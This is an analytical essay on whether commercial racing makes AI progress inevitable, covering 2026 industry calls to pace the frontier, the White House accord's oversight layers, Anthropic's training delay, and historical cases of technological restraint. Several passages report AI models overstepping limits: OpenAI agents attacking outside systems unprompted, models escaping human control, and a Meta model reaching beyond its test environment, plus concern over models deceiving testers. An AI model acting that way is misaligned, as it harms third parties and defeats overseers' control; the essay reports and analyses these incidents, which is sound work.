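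Dependence on investors usually pushes companies to go faster, but some investors may have reason to prefer restraint. In the low-risk example, the managers face a prisoner's dilemma, but an investor who owned half of each company would want both to hold back. The companies' combined payoff is 12 if both hold back, 6 if one races and 1.6 if both race. Real investors may own more of one company than another, and they may expect racing to make the whole industry more valuable. They have also invested heavily in the expectation of growth. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. Still, a large fund with shares in several AI companies has less reason than the companies' managers to care which one wins.

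Chip suppliers could slow every company at once, which no single AI company can do by abstaining. A race sells more chips, though, so they would probably do this only under pressure from governments. But a company without enough chips can't race, however much it fears its rivals. This is an important difference from the shipowners, who could order steamships from many different yards.

These limits get weaker as the number of capable companies grows. If each company independently had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them did would be 53% with six companies and 12% with twenty. Joint restraint is therefore more likely while frontier training is expensive than it will be if falling costs let many more companies take part.

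## What AI companies did after calling for a slowdown

In 2026 the leaders of several frontier companies said publicly that AI was improving too fast. They had therefore given themselves a reason to slow down, and what they did next is a test of the argument that competition leaves them no choice. If that argument is right, we should expect the following:

- Companies will call for a joint slowdown or a law, but none will accept a costly delay alone.
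- Any agreement they sign will leave each of them free to go as fast as before.
- A company that slows down anyway will lose investors, customers or staff.
- Its rivals will use the time to get ahead.

The interesting cases are delays a company could have avoided. Stopping to repair a faulty product does not count against the argument, because a company would do that for profit anyway.

### From a petition to a White House accord

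In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress until people could not understand or control the results, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing how fast capabilities improve, but they did not ask their employers to slow down.

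The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. So some of the people directing the race agreed with the profit argument's description of it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. That knowledge would help if the companies are in a stag hunt. He also hoped that companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

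Amodei went further in September. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he believed that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

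Amodei's plan had three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did, but the steps that would slow anything down depended on other companies and governments, which is what the profit argument predicts.

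Other leaders quickly agreed with Amodei. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised evaluators the same access, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Altman also thought the tradeoffs of emphasizing safety more were worth making. Google's leaders were more guarded. A Google researcher who signed the July statement named Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among those who had publicly supported the *ability* to slow down, which is different from calling for a slowdown now.

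On 29 September President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it hacks other systems
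- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports

The accord improves on promises that apply only to finished models, because it also covers training. But it is voluntary, and none of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models or how much of its research it may automate. A company could have excellent auditors, follow every recommendation and still run a closed loop. Trump called the accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters the accord was "a start".

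*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched products designed to make AI more capable and independent. The accord therefore fits the prediction that companies will sign only agreements that let them develop AI as fast as before.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

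Competition may not be the only reason the accord sets no limit on the speed of AI development. A private agreement to slow down could also be illegal, because competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less or to improve their products more slowly. If all phone makers agreed to release nothing new for a year, customers would be left with old phones, probably at higher prices.

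Saying that the agreement is for safety may not help. A society of engineers in the US barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because the law is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and competitors may not decide otherwise among themselves. Technical cooperation can also be legally risky. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

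An AI company's lawyers would have similar worries about a meeting at which Anthropic and OpenAI agreed not to train any new models before March. Customers could claim that the agreement denied them a better product. In the United States they could also sue for three times their losses, so the companies would still face some legal risk even if the government promised not to prosecute.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. Governments would have to permit the discussions but would not have to take part. Companies could not get such a waiver from the European Union because, as Constantin explains, it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Companies there have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful. The EU has since offered informal protection for standards set by competitors only if they cover sustainability.

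Altman replied that OpenAI did not need an exemption or a new law to begin, according to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026). He and Amodei can both be right. A company may lawfully delay its own training run, publish its reasons and hope that others copy it. The accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work on standards, and an agreement on how to test a model is much easier to defend than one on when to train it. The legal risk is greatest for a joint limit on speed, which companies would need if none of them will slow down alone.

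So the lack of a joint slowdown is weaker evidence for the profit argument than it looks, because the companies might have failed to agree on one even if they had all wanted it. Competition law is not the only obstacle to an agreement. In October Altman described to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that he would find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree. But competition law doesn't stop a company from slowing down alone, so what individual companies did is a better test of the profit argument.

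### What Anthropic did

Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators, offering them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. In October it agreed to an assessment by METR, whose researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

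Letting outsiders in does not slow a company down much, but it makes the company's other promises easier to believe. If Anthropic says it has not used a new model for some purpose, an outsider with a company laptop can look for signs that it has. Competitors might then be more willing to make the same promise.

On 30 November Amodei announced two measures that do affect speed. One is that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry, as part of a proposed law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) takes the gap as a sign of investor pressure.

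Each 14-day wait delays Anthropic's research by less than 14 days, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research *r* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *w* days delays research by *w* × (1 − 1/*r*) days, because the work done during the wait would have taken *w*/*r* days with the new model. A 14-day wait therefore delays research by a little over two days if the new model would make it 20% faster, and by seven days if it would make it twice as fast.

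In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the total effect with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, which studies how quickly AI might develop. In that model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days. These numbers depend on a speculative forecast, but the reasoning behind them is sound as long as each new model is only slightly better than the one before. Both delays are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

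However, like the two-day review in the earlier example, the wait would be a greater burden in a fast closed loop. With ten-day generations, it would more than double the time from one generation to the next. Amodei has compared the wait to the control rods that keep a nuclear reactor from running away. Because the rule is a small burden now, Anthropic's acceptance of it is only modest evidence that the company would keep it in a fast loop.

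The rule also depends on the purpose of the research. Anthropic may use the new model immediately to make AI safer, but a better method for correcting a model's faults may well make it more capable too. Somebody will have to decide which experiments count as safety research, and outside evaluators would be useful for that.

Anthropic also postponed the first and longest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights. It moved staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

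He called six weeks "substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The delay is smaller as a share of Anthropic's own progress. If a company developed its models twice as fast as last year but stopped completely for six weeks, it would still make about 1.8 times as much progress over the year as it did last year. Anthropic did not stop all its research, so it probably lost less progress than this example suggests.

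### What the other companies did

According to a Bloomberg report relayed in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), OpenAI had paused some development before Amodei's essay appeared, and Altman told staff that he was open to slowing down alongside other leading companies. The pause came after several incidents in which models had escaped human control, so it may have been the kind of repair any business would make. It is also hard to count as restraint without knowing how long it lasted.

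In a more lasting change, OpenAI now writes a "safety case" before any training run that it expects to increase capabilities significantly. This is a written argument, supported by evidence, that the run is safe enough to do. It might explain, for instance, how the company would notice if a model started to deceive its testers halfway through training, and who would then stop the run. Altman reasoned that older company policies dealt mainly with releasing finished models and paid too little attention to how a model behaves during development. A safety case slows a company down only if someone is prepared to reject it. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the White House accord that people inside OpenAI had warned its leaders about safety and been dismissed. Months later, the company's models started to break into other organisations' systems.

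Altman also said OpenAI would postpone its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay could relieve some of the pressure from shareholders. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at the same time from private investors, who also want a return.

Google, Meta and xAI all signed the accord, and Meta has disclosed an incident in which one of its models reached beyond its test environment. Such disclosures help other developers, but neither disclosing an incident nor signing the accord shows whether a company has delayed any work. Anthropic's delay is therefore the clearest known case of a frontier company slowing down when nothing had gone wrong.

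### Releases, customers and share prices

The two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, kept releasing better models while they called for a slowdown. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Within about a week, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly equalled it. Anthropic has also held back one frontier model from full internal use and, according to The Straits Times, recently paused the general release of new ones, but it still released Fable 5.2.

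A company can sell models it has already trained while delaying the next one, so this is less inconsistent than it sounds, but the sales help pay for the next model. Customers could not yet have noticed the training delay, because the delayed model would not have been ready in November anyway.

The market's reactions were more surprising. AI stocks fell in September after the leading companies called for a slower pace. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges also unsettled some start-ups that build products on the companies' models. Anthropic nevertheless raised $81 billion on 19 November in the largest stock-market listing on record. The shares fell below the offer price of $83 the following week. On 30 November, when Amodei announced the delay and the waiting period, they rose 15.9% to close at $106.45.

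Investors sold when the whole industry talked about slowing and bought when a single company did it. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the profit argument. A company that slows down alone should lose ground and worry its investors, whereas no company falls behind if they all slow down together.

One day's trading in a newly listed, volatile stock does not prove much, and other news may have moved the price. Investors may also have been relieved to learn in November that the slowdown would last six weeks, plus a two-week wait per model, because in September they did not know how long it would be. The rise is still good evidence that a frontier company can announce a delay of this size without investors punishing it, but they might react very differently to a delay of a year.

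### Restraint, gesture or strategy

Anthropic's defenders see its six-week pause in pretraining as proof that a company can choose safety over speed. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which is expensive. Another commenter asked whether the company might simply be between training runs and using its chips for post-training instead. The suspicion is reasonable, since a six-week gap might have occurred anyway. But many employees would know if the pause was a pretence, and one of them could expose it.

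Amodei's "race to the top" theory explains why restraint might even benefit a company. When new employees have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies then take much more interest in the practice. On this view, competition for staff can push companies towards caution as well as speed. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's evaluators within about a day is a good example, but it demanded little of OpenAI, which has not promised to match the six-week delay.

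Amodei admits that the race to the top works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks that speeding up the field undermines the strategy's purpose. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and that even the best available practices are far from good enough. He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this puts it at a disadvantage.

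Other critics think the measures point in the right direction but are much too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow to 50, but after reading about the 14 days he changed the figure to 85. If superintelligence is six generations away, as he supposes, the total delay would be 84 days even if research stopped completely during each wait.

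Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project welcomed Amodei's essay but thinks making the risk very small would take many years. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he calls for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and seeking a deal with China. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also called for a pause after METR's findings, to last until alignment and security are in much better shape. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first.

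Dearnaley offered a defence of continuing that does not depend on China. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic gets there first and a 60% chance when a rival does, Anthropic would make the world more dangerous by dropping out. The arithmetic is correct, but any company that thinks it is more careful than the others can make the same argument. If three companies each believe they are the most careful, all three will continue, and at least two of them will be wrong.

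A more cynical explanation is that Anthropic wants to hold its rivals back. Amodei has asked governments to require other frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators, which Anthropic already has, and a company that complies with a rule before it becomes law has less to lose from it. One commenter also noticed that the training delay would end at about the time a new Congress took office. The waiting period fits this explanation less well, because it applies only to models that advance the frontier. It would slow the leading company and might never affect one that stayed slightly behind. Mixed motives would not make the delay any less real, since a company can be sincerely worried and also hope to gain from a law.

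Unless Anthropic's six-week delay was a pretence, it disproves the strict version of the profit argument, that commercial pressure rules out any delay at all. A weaker version, that companies can hold back only when doing so leaves their position in the race unchanged, is consistent with what happened in 2026. January could provide a better test. If Anthropic is still dissatisfied with its security and waits again while OpenAI trains a stronger model, Anthropic will be giving up something that its investors and customers can see.

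## Feasible technologies that were held back

Anthropic's six-week delay is too recent to show much about whether restraint can last. People have left other technologies alone for decades, but not all of these cases are evidence against inevitability. Hardly anyone commutes by jetpack, for example, mainly because jetpacks run out of fuel within minutes. A case counts against inevitability only if people could have built the technology with known methods, somebody had a strong reason to want it, and people held back because of harm or principle rather than because it had failed.

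### What counts as a resisted temptation

AI Impacts, the research group where Katja Grace works, collects such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. In each, an actor "might have expected to capture substantial value" from a technology but did not pursue it, because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect that actor.

The last condition rules out ordinary prudence, such as a company dropping a drug because patients would sue. It may be too strict for technologies that endanger their makers along with everyone else. A biologist who abandons an experiment because it might infect her and the rest of the city would only partly meet it. But if the experiment would have worked and made her famous, she still gave up a feasible and tempting technology, so this section includes such cases.

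AI Impacts has investigated three cases in detail, all with enormous sums at stake: geoengineering, nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, geoengineering could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by limiting global warming, at a cost of $1–10 billion. The group is least sure who could have captured that value. A company that cooled the planet could not charge everyone who benefited. Similarly, an earlier Covid vaccine would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might not have earned much more from it. The incentive for any single actor may therefore have been far smaller than the benefit to the world.

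Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has made a much larger and looser collection of about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says need further analysis. The examples in his essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) vary a lot in quality. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for about five thousand years, but only because nobody had thought of it. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in America to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine, although poor batteries seem a simpler explanation. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them, which at least suggests that people may obey a prohibition without much enforcement. A more relevant example is "death dust", a type of radiological weapon that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up.

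### Why the record is hard to read

Maas argues that we underestimate how often people have held back from developing feasible technologies. People remember dangerous new weapons and broken treaties, but a weapon that nobody built gets only a brief mention. Readers who notice it may assume that the weapon would never have worked and that governments would otherwise have raced to build it.

Restraint can also make a technology look worse than it is. Opponents of geoengineering point out that nobody has shown it to be safe, but AI Impacts notes that this is partly because they have opposed even small experiments. Similarly, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new nuclear plants after about 1970, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

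Lists of feasible technologies that were held back can also include some that would never have worked, because inventors exaggerate and stopping a project early can hide its flaws. Maas's list includes Project Excalibur, an American plan to shoot down missiles with X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions. Scientists at the laboratory developing it disagreed about whether its test results were sound, so it is too uncertain an example to count as a working weapon that America chose to give up.

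We can't tell from either collection how often people leave feasible technologies unbuilt, because nobody has counted how many feasible technologies there are. If three quarters of Maas's candidates turned out to be mistakes, the other 40 would still refute the claim that people build everything they can. Forty out of 400 feasible technologies would be a reason to expect restraint fairly often, but 40 out of 40,000 would not. Individual cases can still test claims that allow no exceptions, provided that even the best explanation without restraint fails to account for those cases.

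### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different sources, often different species. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, put a ring of DNA carrying a gene for antibiotic resistance into the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria copied the ring whenever they divided. By October Cohen, Boyer and John Morrow, a Stanford graduate student, had done the same with frog DNA. If bacteria could copy frog genes, they might be able to make human proteins. In May 1974 a New York Times article described the possibility of using colonies of bacteria to produce insulin for diabetics.

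The method was therefore feasible, and scientists and drug companies had good reasons to want it. But *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, and some biologists worried that an altered strain might escape from the laboratory and spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had already put off some of his work with DNA from a tumour virus after a colleague warned him of the danger.

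In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a drug resistance or an ability to make toxins that they did not naturally have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The letter had no legal force and many scientists protested, but *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) says that the moratorium was "universally observed". Berg had led the call for it, Singer had co-written an earlier warning that led to the letter, and nobody was inspecting laboratories, so it is safer to say that there were no known breaches.

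About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 to decide how to proceed with recombinant DNA research. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of it should resume behind barriers that matched the risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* lists "feasible experiments" that nobody should yet perform. These include cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

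The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research in the United States, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in July 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes four levels of physical protection, from ordinary good practice to laboratories with airlocks and showers. For many experiments, the guidelines also required bacteria so weakened that, on average, only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law on the research, but the NIH could withdraw funding from a laboratory that broke the guidelines.

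The full pause had lasted about seven months, and the NIH began to relax its rules in late 1978. By 1995, according to Berg and Singer, scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and most of the work was unregulated. Useful products arrived later than the optimists of 1975 had predicted, but Berg and Singer attributed this to unexpected technical difficulties.

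Commercial interests were present throughout. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium. In 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, which joined a race to clone the human insulin gene. The guidelines required the most secure kind of laboratory for this work. A rival team at UCSF broke the rules in early 1977, when a researcher used a ring of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. After discovering the mistake, the team kept working with the results for a time before eventually destroying them.

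Genentech found a lawful way around the guidelines, which were strict about natural animal DNA because it might contain hidden viruses. The company had chemists build an insulin gene from scratch, and its bacteria were producing human insulin by September 1978, less than five years after the frog experiment.

One could argue that the scientists were only protecting themselves, since they and their staff would have been the first to fall ill. According to *Trust in Science*, Berg also wrote later that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions" on their field. And they lost little by pausing for seven months, because no product was close to sale.

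Even so, the moratorium is good evidence that competitors can agree to a short delay without a law or inspectors. Each scientist could have gained by quietly continuing while the others waited, and apparently none did. This does not show that they could have given up the technology, which they never intended to do. Once there was substantial money to be made, one group broke the rules and another found a technical way around them.

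### Cloned and edited children

To clone a mammal, scientists remove the DNA from an egg, replace it with the nucleus of a cell from the animal they want to copy, and implant the resulting embryo in a surrogate mother. Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in 1996, was the only lamb from 277 such eggs. Other teams then cloned mice, cats and dogs, and in 2013 scientists in Oregon made cloned human embryos as a source of stem cells. In 2018 a team in Shanghai announced that it had produced two healthy cloned macaques by implanting 79 embryos in 21 surrogates.

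A well-funded clinic could therefore probably produce a cloned child today, if it could find enough egg donors and surrogates and was willing to cause many miscarriages. Yet nobody has shown that such a child exists. The company Clonaid announced one in 2002 but never offered any proof. Dozens of countries ban reproductive cloning, and the United Nations General Assembly called for a ban in a nonbinding declaration in 2005.

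Weak demand is a very good alternative explanation for the lack of human cloning. A clone would be a much younger identical twin with a different upbringing, and infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm. Barnett and colleagues similarly say that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. Some people would still want it. Bereaved owners already pay about $50,000 to clone a dog, and some bereaved parents have very likely thought of cloning a child who died. But a few desperate customers are not a strong test of restraint, particularly when so many pregnancies would fail. Human cloning shows that a technology can stay unused when the law forbids it and few people want it.

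Heritable genome editing has attracted richer supporters. CRISPR, a gene-editing tool developed in 2012, can cut DNA at a chosen place so that the cell's repair process changes the sequence there. If scientists edit an embryo, the child can pass the change on to later generations. In 1995, Berg and Singer wrote that nobody should even consider such changes to humans without indisputable medical value and absolute assurance of safety.

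In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. A third child with edited genes was born later. Fathers with HIV could already have uninfected children by simpler methods, so the experiment exposed the children to unknown risks for little benefit. Scientists around the world condemned it, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

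He Jiankui's experiment came only six years after the invention of CRISPR, and it took a single determined scientist. This supports the view that somebody will always go first. But eight years later, only three children are known to have had their genes edited as embryos, and for several years hardly anyone openly tried to follow him.

That changed in 2025. Brian Armstrong, the billionaire founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, offered to fund an American embryo-editing company, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. Three start-ups soon had plans to edit embryos:

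- Bootstrap Bio hoped to begin human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027, but ran out of money in late 2025.
- Manhattan Genomics closed after about four months because its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, had wanted to turn embryo editing into a trillion-dollar business, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Q&A*.
- Preventive started with $30 million from investors including Armstrong and Sam Altman.

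Bootstrap's chief executive told WIRED that the company had promising laboratory results but could not interest enough investors (*Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*). Tie has since founded another company, Origin Genomics. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported in September that Origin was testing its technology for repairing genes in cells. None of these companies is known to have started a pregnancy.

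The law is one reason. US companies need permission from the Food and Drug Administration for trials on people, and Congress has forbidden the agency to accept any application that involves editing embryos. Jewish World Review reports that privately funded laboratory editing of embryos is not banned. Patents are another reason, because the Broad Institute, which licenses several important editing tools, told the magazine Undark that its written licences prohibit using the tools to make heritable changes in humans.

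Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) also contains plenty of evidence for a different explanation, that embryo editing would make little money. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can create several embryos by IVF and choose a healthy one. Editing would mainly help couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders estimated that such couples account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. India may have up to 200 couples who would be certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and sub-Saharan Africa perhaps thousands who would be certain to pass on sickle cell disease, but most of them could not pay enough to earn investors large profits.

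The technology also has a serious fault, because CRISPR may change some of an embryo's cells and miss others. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so even if it tests five and all are correctly edited, the cells that become the child's heart may not be.

Medical editing may be feasible, but it would help very few people. Some enthusiasts accept that this market is tiny and want to use editing to make children taller or cleverer instead. Many more parents might pay for that, but it is not yet feasible, and experts doubt that editing would work for a trait as complex as intelligence.

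This accounts for much of the restraint since 2018, though probably not all of it. Bootstrap chose Honduras because it might avoid American regulation there, so the rules had some effect. Investors who see a legal ban and a scientist imprisoned will also put less money into fixing the technical problems, so restraint may be partly responsible for the poor performance. Restraint will face a harder test if somebody makes embryo editing reliable. Until then, the case is good evidence that restraint can survive a breach, but weaker evidence that it could survive strong demand.

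### Digging with nuclear explosions

A nuclear explosion can move earth very cheaply for its size. In 1957 the US government set up Project Plowshare to find peaceful uses for nuclear explosives. Its supporters hoped to dig harbours, cut a new canal across Central America and release natural gas from hard rock. In 1962 a test called Sedan moved about twelve million tons of earth in the Nevada desert, leaving a crater nearly 400 metres wide. It also spread radioactive dust as far as the Midwest.

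Digging with nuclear explosions worked, and engineers and gas companies wanted to use it, but people who lived near the proposed sites were less keen. One of the first plans was to blast a harbour in north-west Alaska, close to the Inupiat village of Point Hope. The villagers objected, and biologists studying the area warned that fallout would pass from lichen to caribou and then to the people who ate them. The government shelved the plan in 1962. The following year the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to a treaty banning nuclear explosions above ground, along with any that sent radioactive debris across a border. The treaty made it much harder to arrange to blast a canal through Panama.

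Plowshare then concentrated on natural gas. Between 1967 and 1973 it set off nuclear explosions deep under New Mexico and Colorado. These released gas, but it was slightly radioactive and no company could sell it to households. In 1974 Colorado voters required a referendum before any further nuclear explosion in the state. Plowshare ended in 1977, after 27 tests and no commercial projects.

From 1965 to 1988, the Soviet Union carried out more than 120 civil nuclear explosions to survey rock layers, hollow out storage caverns, increase the flow of oil and put out fires at gas wells. During the negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests, China argued for an exception for peaceful explosions, but gave way in 1996. The treaty has never entered into force, yet no country is known to have carried out a civil nuclear explosion since 1988.

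AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists nuclear construction as a plausible case that the group has not investigated. The case is considerably weaker on closer inspection. Excavators and ordinary explosives could dig canals without making anyone leave home. Nuclear blasting produced gas that could not be sold, and gas companies later learned to fracture rock with high-pressure water. Poor performance and cheap substitutes would probably have ended Plowshare, the American program, within a few years even if nobody had protested.

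The harm and the poor performance are hard to separate because radioactivity caused both. A government that did not care about the people of Point Hope could have built the harbour. The end of the Soviet programme is also hard to explain by failure alone, since the programme lasted 23 years and some of its uses worked. It ended largely because governments wanted to stop nuclear weapons tests, and a peaceful explosion can easily disguise one. India had called its first nuclear test, in 1974, a peaceful explosion. The case therefore still shows a modest amount of restraint, but most of it was a by-product of arms control. It is also an example of giving up a technology rather than never building it, since two countries had already used it about 150 times in total.

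### Blinding lasers

By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and they knew that a beam could damage the eyes of anyone who looked into it. Building a weapon to do this deliberately was a small further step. The US Army developed a laser that a soldier could carry like a rifle. It was meant to find and disable enemy sights, but it could also blind a person looking through them. In 1995 a Chinese state company was advertising a portable laser that it said could injure eyes two to three kilometres away.

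Sweden and Switzerland began calling for a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross then brought together doctors, lawyers and soldiers to study the weapons' effects. They concluded that a laser could cause incurable blindness instantly, often before the victim knew anyone had fired. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, published details of the American programmes in 1995. The US government had resisted a ban, but that September it renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently, and in October it cancelled the Army's portable weapon.

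On 13 October 1995, countries meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol that prohibits using lasers "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye permanently, or transferring them to anyone. More than a hundred countries have joined, including the United States, China and Russia. In the 31 years since it was adopted, no army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale.

The ban on blinding laser weapons is narrow, which made it easier to accept. It does not prohibit research, and it allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily or destroy cameras and sensors. It also does not cover blindness caused accidentally by other lawful uses of lasers. Armies therefore lost very little. They could still disable a tank's sights, and they already had plenty of ways to stop a soldier, most of them more reliable than a laser, which smoke or suitable goggles can block. American commanders also had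 a selfish reason to support the ban, because the United States had the most aircraft and a cheap weapon that blinded pilots would have hurt it.

These points explain why restraint was easy, but they do not show that it was unnecessary. The US Army had paid to develop its weapon and was preparing to buy it, and the Chinese manufacturer evidently expected to find customers. Neither weapon had failed. If low military value had been enough to stop them, both projects should have ended without a treaty. Restraint explains more in this case than in the other three, although governments gave up a weapon of modest value with good substitutes.

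### Which claims the cases refute

Human cloning is the clearest counterexample to the claim that somebody *always* builds a technology soon after it becomes feasible. If the cloned macaques are a fair guide, cloning a child has been feasible for at least eight years, longer than the five years that seemed a reasonable meaning of "soon". A defender could narrow the claim to technologies that many people want, which would exclude cloning.

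People did develop the other technologies. Scientists made recombinant DNA before the moratorium, He Jiankui edited embryos that became children, two governments dug craters with nuclear explosions, and engineers built lasers that could blind. Restraint limited how widely or how soon people used these technologies. That was enough to prevent most of the feared harm, because one blinding laser or one radioactive crater does limited damage. The same kind of restraint would be much less useful against a technology whose first working example could cause a catastrophe.

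These cases contradict the claim that even joint action is useless. No laboratory is known to have broken the recombinant DNA moratorium during its seven months, and in three decades no country outside the ban on blinding lasers has undermined it by equipping an army with them. Scientists and governments made these decisions under ordinary political conditions, so it is also false that people never realistically decide to hold back. The cases provide less evidence about the power of a single actor. The NIH had great influence over the laboratories it funded but none over Genentech's budget, and universal disapproval did not stop He Jiankui.

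These examples do not refute the claim that somebody will build a given technology some day. Cloned children may be common in 2150, and blinding lasers could return in a future war.

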